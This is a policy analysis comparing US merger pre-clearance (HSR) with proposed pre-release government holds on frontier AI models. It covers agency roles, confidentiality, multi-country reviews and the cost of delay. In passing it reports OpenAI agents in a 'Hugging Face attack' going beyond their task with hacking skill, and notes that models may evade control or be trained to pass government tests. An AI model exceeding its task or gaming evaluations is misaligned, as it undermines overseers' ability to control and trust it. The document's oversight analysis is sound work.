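Clearance also applies to investigations unrelated to mergers. In June 2024, according to press reports, the agencies divided their inquiries into the AI industry, with the Justice Department taking Nvidia and the FTC taking Microsoft and OpenAI. Only one agency would investigate each company, but Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips and has invested heavily in OpenAI, so the two agencies would probably have needed evidence from some of the same people.

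### One reviewer or two

The commission thought that a single agency would generally be better, but that the disruption of switching to one would probably outweigh the benefits. Its members also reached no consensus on which agency should keep the work. Three would have given it all to the Justice Department.

Two agencies can each specialize, and the commission found little duplication between them. Having two also lets observers compare their performance, as Phillips and Wilson did in 2021 when they criticized the FTC's delays.

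Only one agency investigates each merger, so having two agencies does not provide a second opinion. When the Justice Department's leadership settled the HPE case on weak terms, the states, not the FTC, objected in court.

Unlike the Justice Department, the FTC can continue a merger case before its own judge after losing in court. The commission thought this might put more pressure on companies to settle with the FTC. It wanted the FTC to ask the court for a final ruling, as the Justice Department does, and wanted Congress to end the separate administrative cases for reported mergers.

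The effect of this difference is hard to measure. By 2007, the FTC had gone at least fifteen years without holding a full administrative trial after a loss in court, although in 2005 it left a complaint against the mining company Arch Coal pending for more than eight months after such a loss. The unfairness is clearer, because merging companies cannot choose their reviewer, and the agencies divide reviews by experience in the industry, which has nothing to do with how much proof a court should require.

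### Who does what in AI review

Executive Order 14409 divides tasks among agencies instead of assigning each model to a single agency. The NSA's director decides which models the order covers, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA were responsible for designing the voluntary framework, while the Commerce Department had only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order doesn't make clear which organizations should do technical work such as developing the tests.

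Officials' descriptions of the NSA's reach also differ. In Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), David Sacks says the framework should cover only models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber ability. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that by August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" models.

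The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, was already experienced when Trump signed the order. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Edwards's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026), and had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But it is small and unstable. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's and a tenth of what Khan thought a draft House bill implied. It has no permanent director, and the administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

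In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", named after his preferred term for AI, to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). At its first meeting, on 15 October, the group gave itself a 120-day term, which would end on 12 February 2027, and did not discuss new laws or rules.

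In the published accounts, the Force has no part in testing models before release. Its work so far covers incident reports, infrastructure, law enforcement and the voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November, so the two agencies may again need to decide which of them takes a case.

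| Task | Who leads | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which models the order covers | NSA director | Federal Register |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Federal Register |
| Coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair | Treasury | Federal Register |
| Test models by agreement with developers | CAISI | Edwards |
| Handle incident reports and the response to them | Emil Michael, Defense Department | CNA |
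| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor, Office of Personnel Management | CNA |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson, FTC | CNA |

In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued joint advice on AI agents that take significant actions without instructions. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want developers to share details of such incidents with both CAISI and the NSA, and to file any legally required reports with CISA. As with an HSR filing, more than one agency receives the information, but the published advice does not appear to specify which one would investigate.

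### Which reviewer the proposals choose

Warner's first bill and Gottheimer's would give the review to the NSA. The agency has experts in computer attacks and can handle classified tests, but it also has an interest in the models. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. An NSA examiner might therefore be reluctant to demand that a developer remove a hacking ability the agency wanted to use.

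OpenAI would choose CAISI, and Warner's second bill would create a new board inside the Commerce Department. Either would be closer to the developers' ordinary business than the NSA is. But the department also promotes American industry, and its secretary personally approved the return of Fable 5, so Congress would have to protect the examiners from political pressure.

Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938) would put AI testing under the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and some of the government's largest computers. Developers would have to join a testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no period for the tests and does not require a model to pass them. It requires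 developers to "participate" but does not define when they have done so, so it is unclear whether they could release a model while tests were still under way.

According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Clayton may also let the industry set up its own regulator. A regulator funded by the companies could offer salaries closer to theirs, which would help with the shortage of experts that worries Khan. But it would depend on the companies it was supposed to delay. It could set technical standards and train testers, while a government agency should keep control of the hold.

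### Dividing the work by type of danger

One agency that knows the industry can usually review a whole merger. Frontier models are harder to assign, because the same model may find software flaws, help someone make a biological weapon and act outside its instructions. If the government assigned models by type of danger, many would belong to several agencies at once. Merger clearance had a milder version of this problem when industries converged, and the 2002 agreement included a "Convergence Committee", apparently to deal with it.

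Dividing the tests would be better. The NSA could test a model's hacking ability, the Energy Department could test whether it can help with nuclear and biological weapons, and CAISI could test whether it evades control. The agencies would all test the same version of the model at the same time. Evaluators from other agencies can already join CAISI's tests through its TRAINS Taskforce.

Teams working separately would miss some dangers. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents combined hacking skill with a willingness to go beyond their task, and a team that tested only one of these might have missed the danger of the two together. At least one test should therefore cover both. The teams should also share any way around the safeguards as soon as they find it, since a method that gets a model to give hacking advice may also get it to give biological advice.

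Someone must then combine the agencies' results into one decision. The agencies cannot average them, because a low score in biology does not make a model's hacking ability any safer. But if any agency could open a second phase alone, false alarms would add up. If each of three agencies wrongly reported serious doubts about one harmless model in ten, and their errors were independent, 27% of harmless models would go to a second phase (1 − 0.9³). One lead agency should check the written reasons before the hold continues and let the second phase open unless they are clearly inadequate.

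Congress should name the lead agency in the statute, so that agencies don't spend part of the hold disputing who is in charge. The lead agency would receive the submission, track the deadline, divide computing time among the testers and send the developer a single set of requests. Commerce would suit this role better than the NSA, because it already has testing agreements with the main developers and less interest in using the models for hacking. But Commerce's CAISI could not do the job with $10 million a year and no permanent director. Unless Congress gave CAISI more money and staff, the NSA would probably control the reviews in practice, even if the statute named Commerce.

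## Confidentiality of what companies file

A merger filing can contain a company's plans, the names of its customers and its executives' private views of their rivals. The HSR Act compels companies to hand this material over, and section 18a(h) of title 15 requires the agencies to keep it secret. That provision, quoted in full in the federal appeals court decision *Lieberman v. Federal Trade Commission* (2d Cir. 1985), exempts filings from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It also states that no filed material "may be made public". The agencies may still disclose what is relevant to an administrative or court proceeding, and Congress and its committees may see everything.

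The Senate first passed a bill in 1976 that would have let anyone obtain merger filings through a freedom-of-information request, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Mattox v. Federal Trade Commission* (1985). The final Act followed the House bill instead. Rodino explained that outsiders could not force the agencies to release a filing and that the agencies could not release one voluntarily.

### What outsiders can learn

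Even the existence of a filing is secret. In 2018 the FTC office that runs the program told an inquirer that, apart from notices of early termination, neither the FTC nor the Justice Department could say whether a company had filed. The Act requires those notices, and a May list in the Federal Register (2026) gives each transaction's number and the parties' names. A buyer that wants to keep a deal quiet therefore has a reason not to ask for early termination.

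The rule is looser once a company has announced its deal. Under the Federal Trade Commission's *Notice of Policy of Disclosing Investigations of Announced Mergers* (1997), the agency may confirm that it is investigating a merger if one of the parties has disclosed the deal in a press release or a public filing, but not if the only source is a newspaper report. The agency still won't describe the investigation or say whether the companies have filed.

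Outsiders can learn a lot about the agencies' rules and the mergers they challenge, but very little about other mergers. The annual report gives totals, and a complaint or consent order explains why an agency objected to a particular deal. According to the International Competition Network's *ICN Merger Notification and Procedures Template* (2021), the FTC also publishes its informal answers to lawyers' questions about who must file, after removing identifying details.

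### The 1985 cases

State attorneys general can sue under federal law to block a merger. In 1984 several of them asked the FTC for papers on two oil deals, Texaco's purchase of Getty and Chevron's merger with Gulf, and promised to keep the papers confidential. The FTC refused after deciding, by three votes to two, that the Act did not allow it to share such papers with states. Two commissioners said that the agency had routinely shared them since at least 1979, but the Justice Department had always refused.

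Texas sued, as did a group of four states led by Connecticut. The trial judges disagreed with each other, but both appeals courts ruled for the FTC. The courts reasoned that Congress would hardly have needed to write an exception for itself unless confidential disclosure to officials counted as making material public. The Second Circuit also doubted that Congress wanted the staffs of fifty attorneys general "sitting as oversight committees" over federal merger decisions. The four states had first asked for both the companies' papers and the memoranda FTC staff had written from them. In court they sought only the memoranda, but the judges thought this made no difference, so the secrecy covers the agencies' own analysis as well as the companies' papers.

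The Second Circuit called the question difficult, and Rodino had already written that he did not remember Congress considering it. After the rulings, states could still challenge a merger, but they could not see the federal file without the companies' consent, which lawyers call a waiver. In 1987 the states created a Voluntary Pre-Merger Disclosure Compact, described in *State Antitrust Merger Enforcement*, to encourage companies to send them copies of their filings. If a company refused, the state could issue a subpoena.

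### State filing laws

Washington and Colorado stopped relying on consent in 2025, and California has since followed. All three adopted versions of a model act completed in 2024 by the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states to adopt. Under California's version, a company that files under the HSR Act must also send the form to the state's attorney general if its principal place of business is in California. It must do the same if its annual sales there of the products involved in the deal reach 20% of the basic federal threshold, which is currently about $26.8 million in sales. Companies based in the state must also send the attached documents, while the others send them only on request. Washington has an additional trigger for health care providers, according to Mayer Brown's *State Pre-Merger Notification Legislation Tracker* (2026).

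| State | Start date | Deadline | Filing fee | Maximum penalty per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 27 July 2025 | Same time as the federal filing | None | $10,000 |
| Colorado | 6 August 2025 | Same time as the federal filing | None | $10,000 |
| California | 1 January 2027 | One business day after the federal filing | $500 or $1,000, plus $500 in some cases | $25,000 |

The first two start dates come from Morgan Lewis' *Mini-HSR Acts Take Effect in Washington and Colorado* (2025), and the other terms come from National Law Review's *The Golden State Goes HSR*. None of the three laws makes companies wait before closing. Indiana may be the fourth state with such a law. Mondaq's *California's “Mini-HSR” Antitrust Filing Arrives In 2027* reports that Indiana's legislature has passed a similar bill, but it is unclear whether the governor has signed it. Hawaii, New York, West Virginia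 and the District of Columbia have also considered bills.

California's attorney general may not even reveal that a company has filed, but may share the filing with the federal agencies. The office may also share it with states that have similar laws and equal confidentiality protections, after giving the company five business days' notice, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Uniform Antitrust Pre-Merger Notification Act*. It must generally return or destroy the material within 120 days of closing or when any related court case ends. KEYT's *New state law adds reporting requirement for major mergers in California* (2026) reports that business groups thought the law was pointless because the state already obtained filings through confidentiality agreements.

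Elizabeth Odette, who leads the state attorneys general's antitrust task force, said that Washington and Colorado, the first two states to receive the filings, had got "way more submissions than they would have liked" without the funding they wanted (Brown, 2026, *'More time' would help states investigating AI mergers*). She also said the filings had made it easier for them to tell which mergers to pursue.

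States still need waivers because these laws give them the initial filing but not the answers to a second request. The laws also cannot change section 18a(h), which stops federal officials from discussing their own copies with the states. The federal government has become friendlier to state enforcement, though. In October 2026 the Justice Department said it welcomed state leadership on mergers with mainly local effects, according to Foley & Lardner's *Why State AGs Belong On Every Antitrust Risk Checklist* (2026).

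### Once a case reaches court

When an agency sues, the exception for proceedings lets it use the filings as evidence. Court evidence is normally public, so the parties ask the judge for a protective order, which limits who may read confidential documents and what they may do with them. Typically, a company's outside lawyers and experts can read a competitor's documents but its managers cannot, and the public gets redacted copies of the briefs. Competitors and customers who helped the agency need this protection most, because the merging companies would otherwise get the documents they supplied. California's law allows disclosure in a proceeding only under a protective order, whereas section 18a(h) does not mention one.

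People who want to comment on a settlement get less access than the parties to a case. In 1984 Chrysler asked for FTC materials on a proposed settlement that would allow a joint venture between General Motors and Toyota. According to the Second Circuit, the FTC thought that section 18a(h) did not prevent disclosure for this purpose but that another statute did. A competitor could therefore comment on the settlement only without reading the evidence behind it.

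### Does secrecy make companies more open?

The usual argument for secrecy is that companies disclose more when they know rivals will not read what they submit. The Fifth Circuit suggested that Congress may have had this in mind, but admitted that the record does not show it. The argument is weaker for the form, where a company that leaves out required material risks a daily fine, than for the letters staff send in the first thirty days, which a company answers voluntarily and as briefly as it likes.

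Another reason for secrecy is the damage a leak could do. California's law cites the risk of "material harm to the filing companies" and of securities violations, such as trading by people who learn of a takeover before its announcement. These reasons are strongest before the deal is public and weaken after it closes.

Because the filings are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the staff examined a deal carefully, missed something or gave in to lobbying. Congress can see the filings, but only if a committee takes an interest. The annual totals are useful for judging the program as a whole, but they do not show whether the agencies were right about any particular merger.

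### What an AI examiner would have to protect

A model's weights are worth far more to a thief than a merger filing. The filing describes two companies' plans, which soon go out of date, but someone who copies the weights has the product itself. Examiners need a version without safeguards for some tests, so a thief might get a copy with the safeguards already removed. Records of training methods are valuable too, because a competitor or a foreign government could use them to skip expensive experiments.

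A test report showing that a model can plan an attack on a water system may have to include the plan, and releasing the report would endanger the public more than the developer. A merging company can waive the secrecy of its own filing because it bears most of the risk of disclosure. A developer should need the examiner's agreement before disclosing a dangerous test result.

Access to a running model is also riskier than access to documents because people can use the model. An official could use it to search for software flaws for reasons unrelated to the review, and an intruder with the official's stolen password could do the same without breaking into the developer's network. Leaving the weights on the developer's computers would reduce the risk of theft, but the developer could then observe the government's tests and train its next model to pass them. The examiner could instead run the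 tests on isolated computers under joint control, though this would take more time and money. If the examiner needs its own copy of the weights, it should log every use and delete the copy soon after the review. It would have little reason to keep a model for the 120 days that California allows for merger papers.

Executive Order 14409 addresses confidentiality in one clause. In the Federal Register text, developers give access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The list covers most of the right subjects, and the word "use" could limit what the NSA does with a model it receives for testing. But the order leaves the actual terms to the framework and creates no rights developers could enforce in court. If an official leaked a model, the developer would have to rely on other laws or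 a separate agreement.

A statute could protect submissions more securely, and suitable wording already exists in section 4588 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Exemption from disclosure*. That section covers filings under part of the defense production laws and closely resembles section 18a(h). Its exceptions for Congress and for proceedings are "subject to appropriate confidentiality and classification requirements", which would suit partly classified tests.

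An AI statute should also specify what the states may see, so that courts do not have to guess as they did in 1985. California already regulates frontier developers under SB 53 and may want to know what federal examiners found. They could send the state the outcome of a review and a summary of the risks. Sending model weights to state offices would create many more places to steal them from.

### Secret tests and secret rules

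The order calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities. It does not call for a classified framework, but De Mooy reports that the White House has decided to keep the framework secret too. She also writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly directed CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model assessments. Her article is an opinion piece, and she presents the CAISI instruction as reported by others, so it is less certain than the framework's secrecy. If both accounts are right, the public lost a source of government test results just as a secret review began.

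| | HSR reviews | Reviews under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a submission | Secret by statute | Confidential, on terms not published |
| Existence of a submission | Secret, except where the agencies grant early termination | No duty to publish |
| Who is covered, and for how long | Published in the Act and the rules | Order published; threshold and framework secret |
| How reviewers judge a case | Published guidelines | Classified tests |
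| Outcomes | Challenges and settlements published; other reviews mostly appear only in totals | No duty to publish |

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could prepare a model for them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American examiners can detect. But publishing the length of a review, the official in charge or the way to appeal would reveal none of this. De Mooy points out that export-control rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Hacking ability is harder to reduce to one number, but the government could still name the kinds that lead to a review.

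The choice of trusted partners also needs public rules. By De Mooy's count, roughly 100 organizations have early access, and nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. A security company with early access can prepare for a new model weeks before its competitors, and an excluded company does not know what it would have to show to qualify.

De Mooy wants every review to end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. The developer would get written reasons, with only narrow redactions for national security, and the public would get prompt notice of any restriction. If the reviewers failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the program unless Congress renewed it.

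She also suggests letting companies advertise that a model has completed the review, as a reward for taking part. This could mislead customers while the rules are secret, because they might think that completing the review means the model was approved. The end of a merger waiting period does not mean that the agencies approve of the deal, but the Act is public, so anyone can check this.

Some test results could be public too. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic said that much weaker models could produce the same exploit. The government could have confirmed or denied this in one sentence without publishing the exploit, which would have given customers some basis for judging whether the shutdown was justified.

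## Reviews in several countries and the cost of delay

A merger between two global companies can need clearance in a dozen countries. The European Union and many countries forbid closing during a review, so the slowest review determines the closing date. The companies can rarely close in some countries and wait in others, because the shares of the company being bought usually change hands all at once.

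The merger contract also makes each approval a condition of closing. When the software company Synopsys agreed to buy Ansys, it told shareholders that closing depended on the end of the HSR waiting period and approval under certain other antitrust and foreign investment laws. If any of these conditions is still unmet, neither company has to close.

Each additional country that reviews a deal makes it less likely to close on time. Suppose a deal needs nine approvals, and each authority has a 95% chance of finishing before the contract expires. If the reviews were independent, the chance that all nine finished in time would be 63% (0.95⁹). In practice they are not independent, because authorities talk to each other and often worry about the same products, but a deal can still fail because of a single country.

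### Three deals that waited for China

Qualcomm, which makes chips for phones, agreed in October 2016 to buy NXP, a Dutch maker of chips for cars. Qualcomm received American approval the following April, according to The Wall Street Journal's *EU Clears Qualcomm Takeover Of NXP* (2018). The European Commission and South Korea approved the deal on 18 January 2018, after Qualcomm promised to leave some wireless patents out of the purchase and to keep its chips compatible with competitors' chips. Qualcomm (2018) announced that it had eight of the nine approvals it needed and lacked only China's.

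In April 2018 China's Commerce Ministry asked Qualcomm and NXP to withdraw their notification and file again. A Chinese review could last at most 180 days, so refiling gave officials more time, much as pull-and-refile does in the United States. The companies moved the outside date, after which either could abandon the deal, from 25 April to 25 July. By April their American clearance was a year old, so they had also refiled under the HSR Act and waited again until 17 April.

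Guo (2018) reported in *China's Silence Sounds Death Knell for Qualcomm's NXP Deal* that China's regulator had still said nothing when the contract expired at 11:59 p.m. on 25 July. Qualcomm ended the deal and owed NXP $2 billion the next day. On 27 July the regulator said that Qualcomm's proposed remedies had not resolved its competition concerns, and that it regretted the companies' decision to give up. In *Merger Control in China Following the Termination of Qualcomm/NXP*, the law firm McDermott considers it plausible that politics contributed. It infers this from the timing, since the review seemed to run into trouble after the Trump administration threatened large tariffs in early July. China never prohibited the deal, so it never had to publish reasons that a court or anyone else could examine.

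Intel's planned purchase of Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli company that makes chips for other firms, ended in much the same way. The companies signed their contract on 15 February 2022, and it expired eighteen months later. City A.M.'s *Intel* reports that American and European regulators had cleared the deal but China had not ruled in time. Intel (2023) gave as its only reason "the inability to obtain in a timely manner the regulatory approvals", and Tower Semiconductor's *Tower Announces Termination of Intel Acquisition Agreement* (2023) doesn't name a country either. Intel paid Tower a termination fee of $353 million.

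Synopsys came within a day of its own deadline. In January 2024 it signed a contract with Ansys. Synopsys makes software for designing chips, and Ansys makes software that simulates how products will behave. On 14 May China's regulator told Synopsys that the deal was too small to meet the Chinese filing thresholds but that it had to notify anyway, according to TheFly's *Synopsys says China regulator requires notification on Ansys transaction*. Synopsys (2025) announced on 10 January 2025 that the European Commission had approved the deal in Phase I. Britain approved it in March, after the companies agreed to sell some businesses to Keysight Technologies, according to Manufacturing Dive. The FTC settled with the companies on 28 May. By 30 June Synopsys had clearance everywhere except China.

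The American government had meanwhile made the Chinese review harder. RCR Wireless' *Synopsys closes on $35B Ansys acquisition* describes how new American export restrictions forced Synopsys to suspend sales to China in June. Washington had lifted them by 2 July. Reuters' *China gives conditional nod to Synopsys-Ansys deal, removing last major hurdle* (2025) reports that China approved the deal on 14 July, one day before the contract's deadline. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the approval was connected to the lifting of the restrictions.

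China also set conditions. MLex's *Synopsys-Ansys merger approved by China's SAMR with conditions* (2025) lists the sale of Synopsys's optical simulation business and Ansys's power analysis software, along with ten years of conduct remedies. Bloomberg's *Synopsys Set to Close $35 Billion Ansys Deal After China’s Nod* (2025) reports that Synopsys may not refuse customers' requests to renew their contracts. Western authorities had already required nearly the same sales, so the conduct remedies were probably China's main gain from deciding last.

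| | Qualcomm and NXP | Intel and Tower | Synopsys and Ansys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract signed | October 2016 | 15 February 2022 | 15 January 2024 |
| United States | April 2017, and again on 17 April 2018 | Cleared | 28 May 2025 |
| European Union | 18 January 2018 | Cleared | January 2025 |
| China | No decision in time | No decision in time | 14 July 2025 |
| Last outside date | 25 July 2018 | 15 August 2023 | 15 July 2025, then moved to 15 August |
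| Result | Abandoned | Abandoned | Closed on 17 July 2025 |
| Buyer's fee | $2 billion, paid | $353 million, paid | $1.5 billion, avoided |

### How authorities coordinate

Authorities reviewing the same merger try to avoid contradictory decisions. Confidentiality laws such as section 18a(h) stop them from freely exchanging the companies' documents, so they ask the companies for waivers. With waivers, officials can compare evidence, discuss remedies and agree on a rough timetable. Companies usually consent because they would rather sell one business to one buyer than make a different sale to satisfy each authority. Synopsys and Ansys, for example, satisfied the authorities reviewing their merger with sales to a single buyer, Keysight.

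Lawyers also stagger the filings. A European review may need months of pre-notification, while an American clearance expires after a year, so a company that files too early in the United States may have to file again, as Qualcomm did. But coordination only helps if each authority wants to finish, because a waiver gives officials access to documents without obliging them to decide.

It is easy to blame the wrong authority for a long wait. ACT | The App Association criticizes Britain because more than a year passed between the start of its review of American Express Global Business Travel's purchase of a competitor, CWT, and the closing in September 2025. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened the review in June 2024, provisionally found in November that the deal would harm competition, then changed its mind and cleared it on 6 March 2025. But Britain did not cause the last six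 months of the wait. The US Justice Department had sued to block the deal in January 2025 and did not drop the case until late July.

### What merger contracts show about delay

A merger contract shows how two well-advised companies valued the risk of delay before they knew how long the reviews would take. It sets an outside date, which limits how long they are willing to wait. If only regulatory approvals are missing on that date, many contracts extend it by a few months, automatically or at one company's request. The Synopsys contract set an outside date of 15 January 2025, which could be extended to 15 July 2025 and then to 15 January 2026.

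The companies nevertheless had to amend the contract on 15 July, according to Synopsys' *Form 8-K* (2025). They probably could no longer use the last extension because it applied only while approvals were missing, and China's had arrived the day before. The amendment gave them until 15 August, and they closed the deal on 17 July. It also barred a company from ending the contract at the deadline if its own breach was the main reason the deal had not closed. Without such a clause, a buyer that regretted the price could stall the regulators and then withdraw.

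A reverse termination fee compensates the seller if the buyer cannot get approval. While a company waits to be sold, its employees may leave, customers may postpone orders, and other bidders may lose interest. The fee also gives the buyer a reason to offer regulators more concessions. Synopsys' *SNPS 8K*, a securities filing from January 2024, describes a $1.5 billion fee that Synopsys would owe in specified circumstances, including termination after an antitrust injunction. Ansys, the seller, would owe $950 million in other cases, such as accepting a better offer.

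Fees differ widely, even as a share of the price. Synopsys's was about 4.3%, Qualcomm's about 4.5% and Intel's about 6.5%. Adobe paid Figma $1 billion, or 5%, when they abandoned their merger in December 2023. In 2025, Union Pacific promised Norfolk Southern $2.5 billion, or about 3% of a deal worth $85 billion. The companies expected regulators to examine all these deals closely, so the fees are weak evidence of what is usual in ordinary mergers, many of which have none.

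Some termination fees grow with time. The fee that Microsoft would owe Activision if the deal failed began at $2 billion and rose in steps to $3 billion by April 2023. When the companies extended their contract that July, they raised it to as much as $4.5 billion. A few buyers instead promise a "ticking fee", a small addition to the price for each day or month the closing is late. Ticking fees are more direct evidence of what delay costs, because the seller receives them even if the deal succeeds, while a termination fee mainly reflects the cost of the deal failing.

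Neither kind of fee measures the public's loss. The companies negotiate over who will bear the risk, so the size of the fee depends on how badly each wants the deal and how likely they think a refusal is. A seller with several bidders can demand a large fee even if it would lose little from waiting. Customers take no part in the negotiation. They lose from every month of delay if a merger would lower prices and gain if it would raise them, but Qualcomm's $2 billion fee would have been the same in either case.

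### Releasing a model country by country

A merger authority can stop a global deal because the companies can't easily leave its country out. An AI developer can leave a country out of a release by blocking users by location and billing address, and can open the service there later. Some users will get around the block, but most businesses won't risk it.

Developers have already released products in Europe later than elsewhere:

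- Google opened its Bard chatbot to American and British users in March 2023 and to the European Union in July, after questions from the Irish data protection regulator.
- Apple introduced its AI features in the United States in October 2024 and on European iPhones about five months later. It blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on large technology platforms that Apple has long opposed.
- OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU at the end of February 2025.

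In all three cases the developer launched in the United States without waiting for the EU. A European release hold would probably also delay a model for Europeans and almost nobody else. Since August 2023, China has required a filing and a security assessment before a generative AI service can launch there (Qi, 2026, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*). These rules control what the Chinese public can use, but they do not stop an American company from launching in the United States.

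A local hold can protect a product's users from harms such as misuse of their data. It does much less against cyberattacks or biological weapons. If a model that is good at hacking is available in Brazil but not in France, someone in Brazil can use it to attack a French hospital, while the hospital's security staff can't use it to find security flaws first. A country that is alone in holding back the model may therefore end up slightly less safe.

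A developer's home government, by contrast, can punish the company wherever its customers are. Senator Warner's first bill would require access before a model enters "interstate or foreign commerce", so an American developer could not avoid the wait by launching in Canada. In the Fable 5 suspension, an order about foreign nationals took the model offline worldwide. Most of the leading developers are American, so the United States could hold back most frontier models worldwide without any other country's agreement. It could not hold back a Chinese developer's models, and no government could hold back a model once someone had published its weights.

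American examiners could still benefit from something like the merger waiver. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. If several countries adopted holds, a developer could consent to let them share test results, and they might all be able to rely on one set of dangerous experiments. The holds could then run at the same time, so a worldwide launch would wait only as long as the longest hold.

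### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has no waiting period for general-purpose models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but it does not have to wait for an answer before releasing the model. By release, it must have prepared technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. For models above the threshold, it must also run safety tests (including attempts to make the model misbehave), reduce any serious risks it finds, and protect the model from theft.

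Most of these duties continue after release. The developer must keep the documentation current and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, run its own tests on the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

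The EU's AI Act requires makers of AI systems for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, to complete a conformity assessment before sale, which in many cases they carry out themselves. But the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, and they apply to particular uses of AI, not to the release of a frontier model as such. For frontier models, the European system therefore resembles American merger law before 1976 in that the government can act against a harmful product but cannot make the company wait. It differs in that the Commission usually knows about a model before its release.

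### The cost of a thirty-day hold

No public contract puts a price on the delay of an AI model, but a simple formula gives an idea of the size:

cost = annual revenue × share that depends on the new model × days held ÷ 365

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Most customers would keep paying for the old model during a hold, and the share of revenue that depends on a new one is unknown. The table shows three guesses, in billions of dollars of revenue.

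| Days held | 10% depends on the new model | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 1.61 |
| 30 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 2.30 |
| 45 | 0.86 | 1.73 | 3.45 |
| 90 | 1.73 | 3.45 | 6.90 |

These figures are only illustrative. With a share of 20%, a thirty-day hold postpones about $1.15 billion in revenue, but the developer's loss depends on whether the hold also delays the end of the model's sales. Suppose the model would have sold for a year. If it still sells for a full year, starting thirty days later, the developer loses only the interest on the late payments, about $115 million at 10% a year. If a better model replaces it on the original date, the developer loses the whole $1.15 billion.

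The second case is a real possibility, because AI models go out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the top model stays in the lead for a median of about seven weeks. A 30-day wait would take up about 60% of that time. ACT | The App Association similarly argues that delaying AI mergers does more damage than delaying mergers in slower industries, because a state-of-the-art product may be surpassed within months. The association represents companies that want faster reviews, but Epoch's figure supports it on this point.

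However, a developer loses its lead only if its competitors don't have to wait as long. If every new frontier model waits thirty days, the leader keeps its seven-week lead. But a developer sent to a second phase could wait ninety days while a rival's model passed in thirty, and those extra sixty days are longer than the median lead. Exempt models, such as the open ones under the current framework, also gain time on models that are held.

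The formula also helps judge penalties. At a share of 20%, the new model earns about $38 million a day. Senator Hawley's bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying. A company of this size could treat that as a minor expense unless the government asked for far more. The HSR Act's daily penalty of about $53,000 would be negligible.

Like a termination fee, the figure covers only what the company could lose. Customers may value the model at more than they pay for it, and a hospital or laboratory that gets it a month late permanently loses some of that value. But a hold that prevented one large cyberattack could save the public more than $1.15 billion. Whether a hold is worth its cost depends mostly on how often examiners would find something serious, and there are too few public results to estimate that.

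### Could a hold make models worse?

Qi argues that mandatory delays can lower the quality of the models that developers release. The paper is a March 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and Qi labels it "preliminary and incomplete". It is still useful because it formalizes a common worry that developers will rush to get into the queue.

Qi imagines two companies building similar models. Each model improves with time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and a better model does less harm. The company that releases first gets more than half the market. Both would earn more by waiting, but each fears that the other will move first, so they release too early. In Qi's numerical example, they release at time 0.38, but the best time for society would be 2.64.

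A government then makes each company wait a fixed period after announcing that its model is finished, and the company may not improve the model during the wait. Qi claims that the companies respond by announcing earlier, by exactly the length of the delay, so the models would come out on the same date as before but with less work put into them. In the example, a delay of half the original time would cut quality from about 0.32 to 0.17 on a scale from zero to one.

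The proof in the appendix does not support this claim. The delay applies equally to the company that announces first and the one that follows, so it reduces both payoffs by the same proportion. That proportion cancels out when Qi compares the payoffs, leaving the same condition as without a delay. The companies would therefore announce their models at time 0.38, as before, and release them later at the same quality. Society would be slightly better off in the example, because under Qi's figures such an early release is harmful overall, and the delay postpones the harm.

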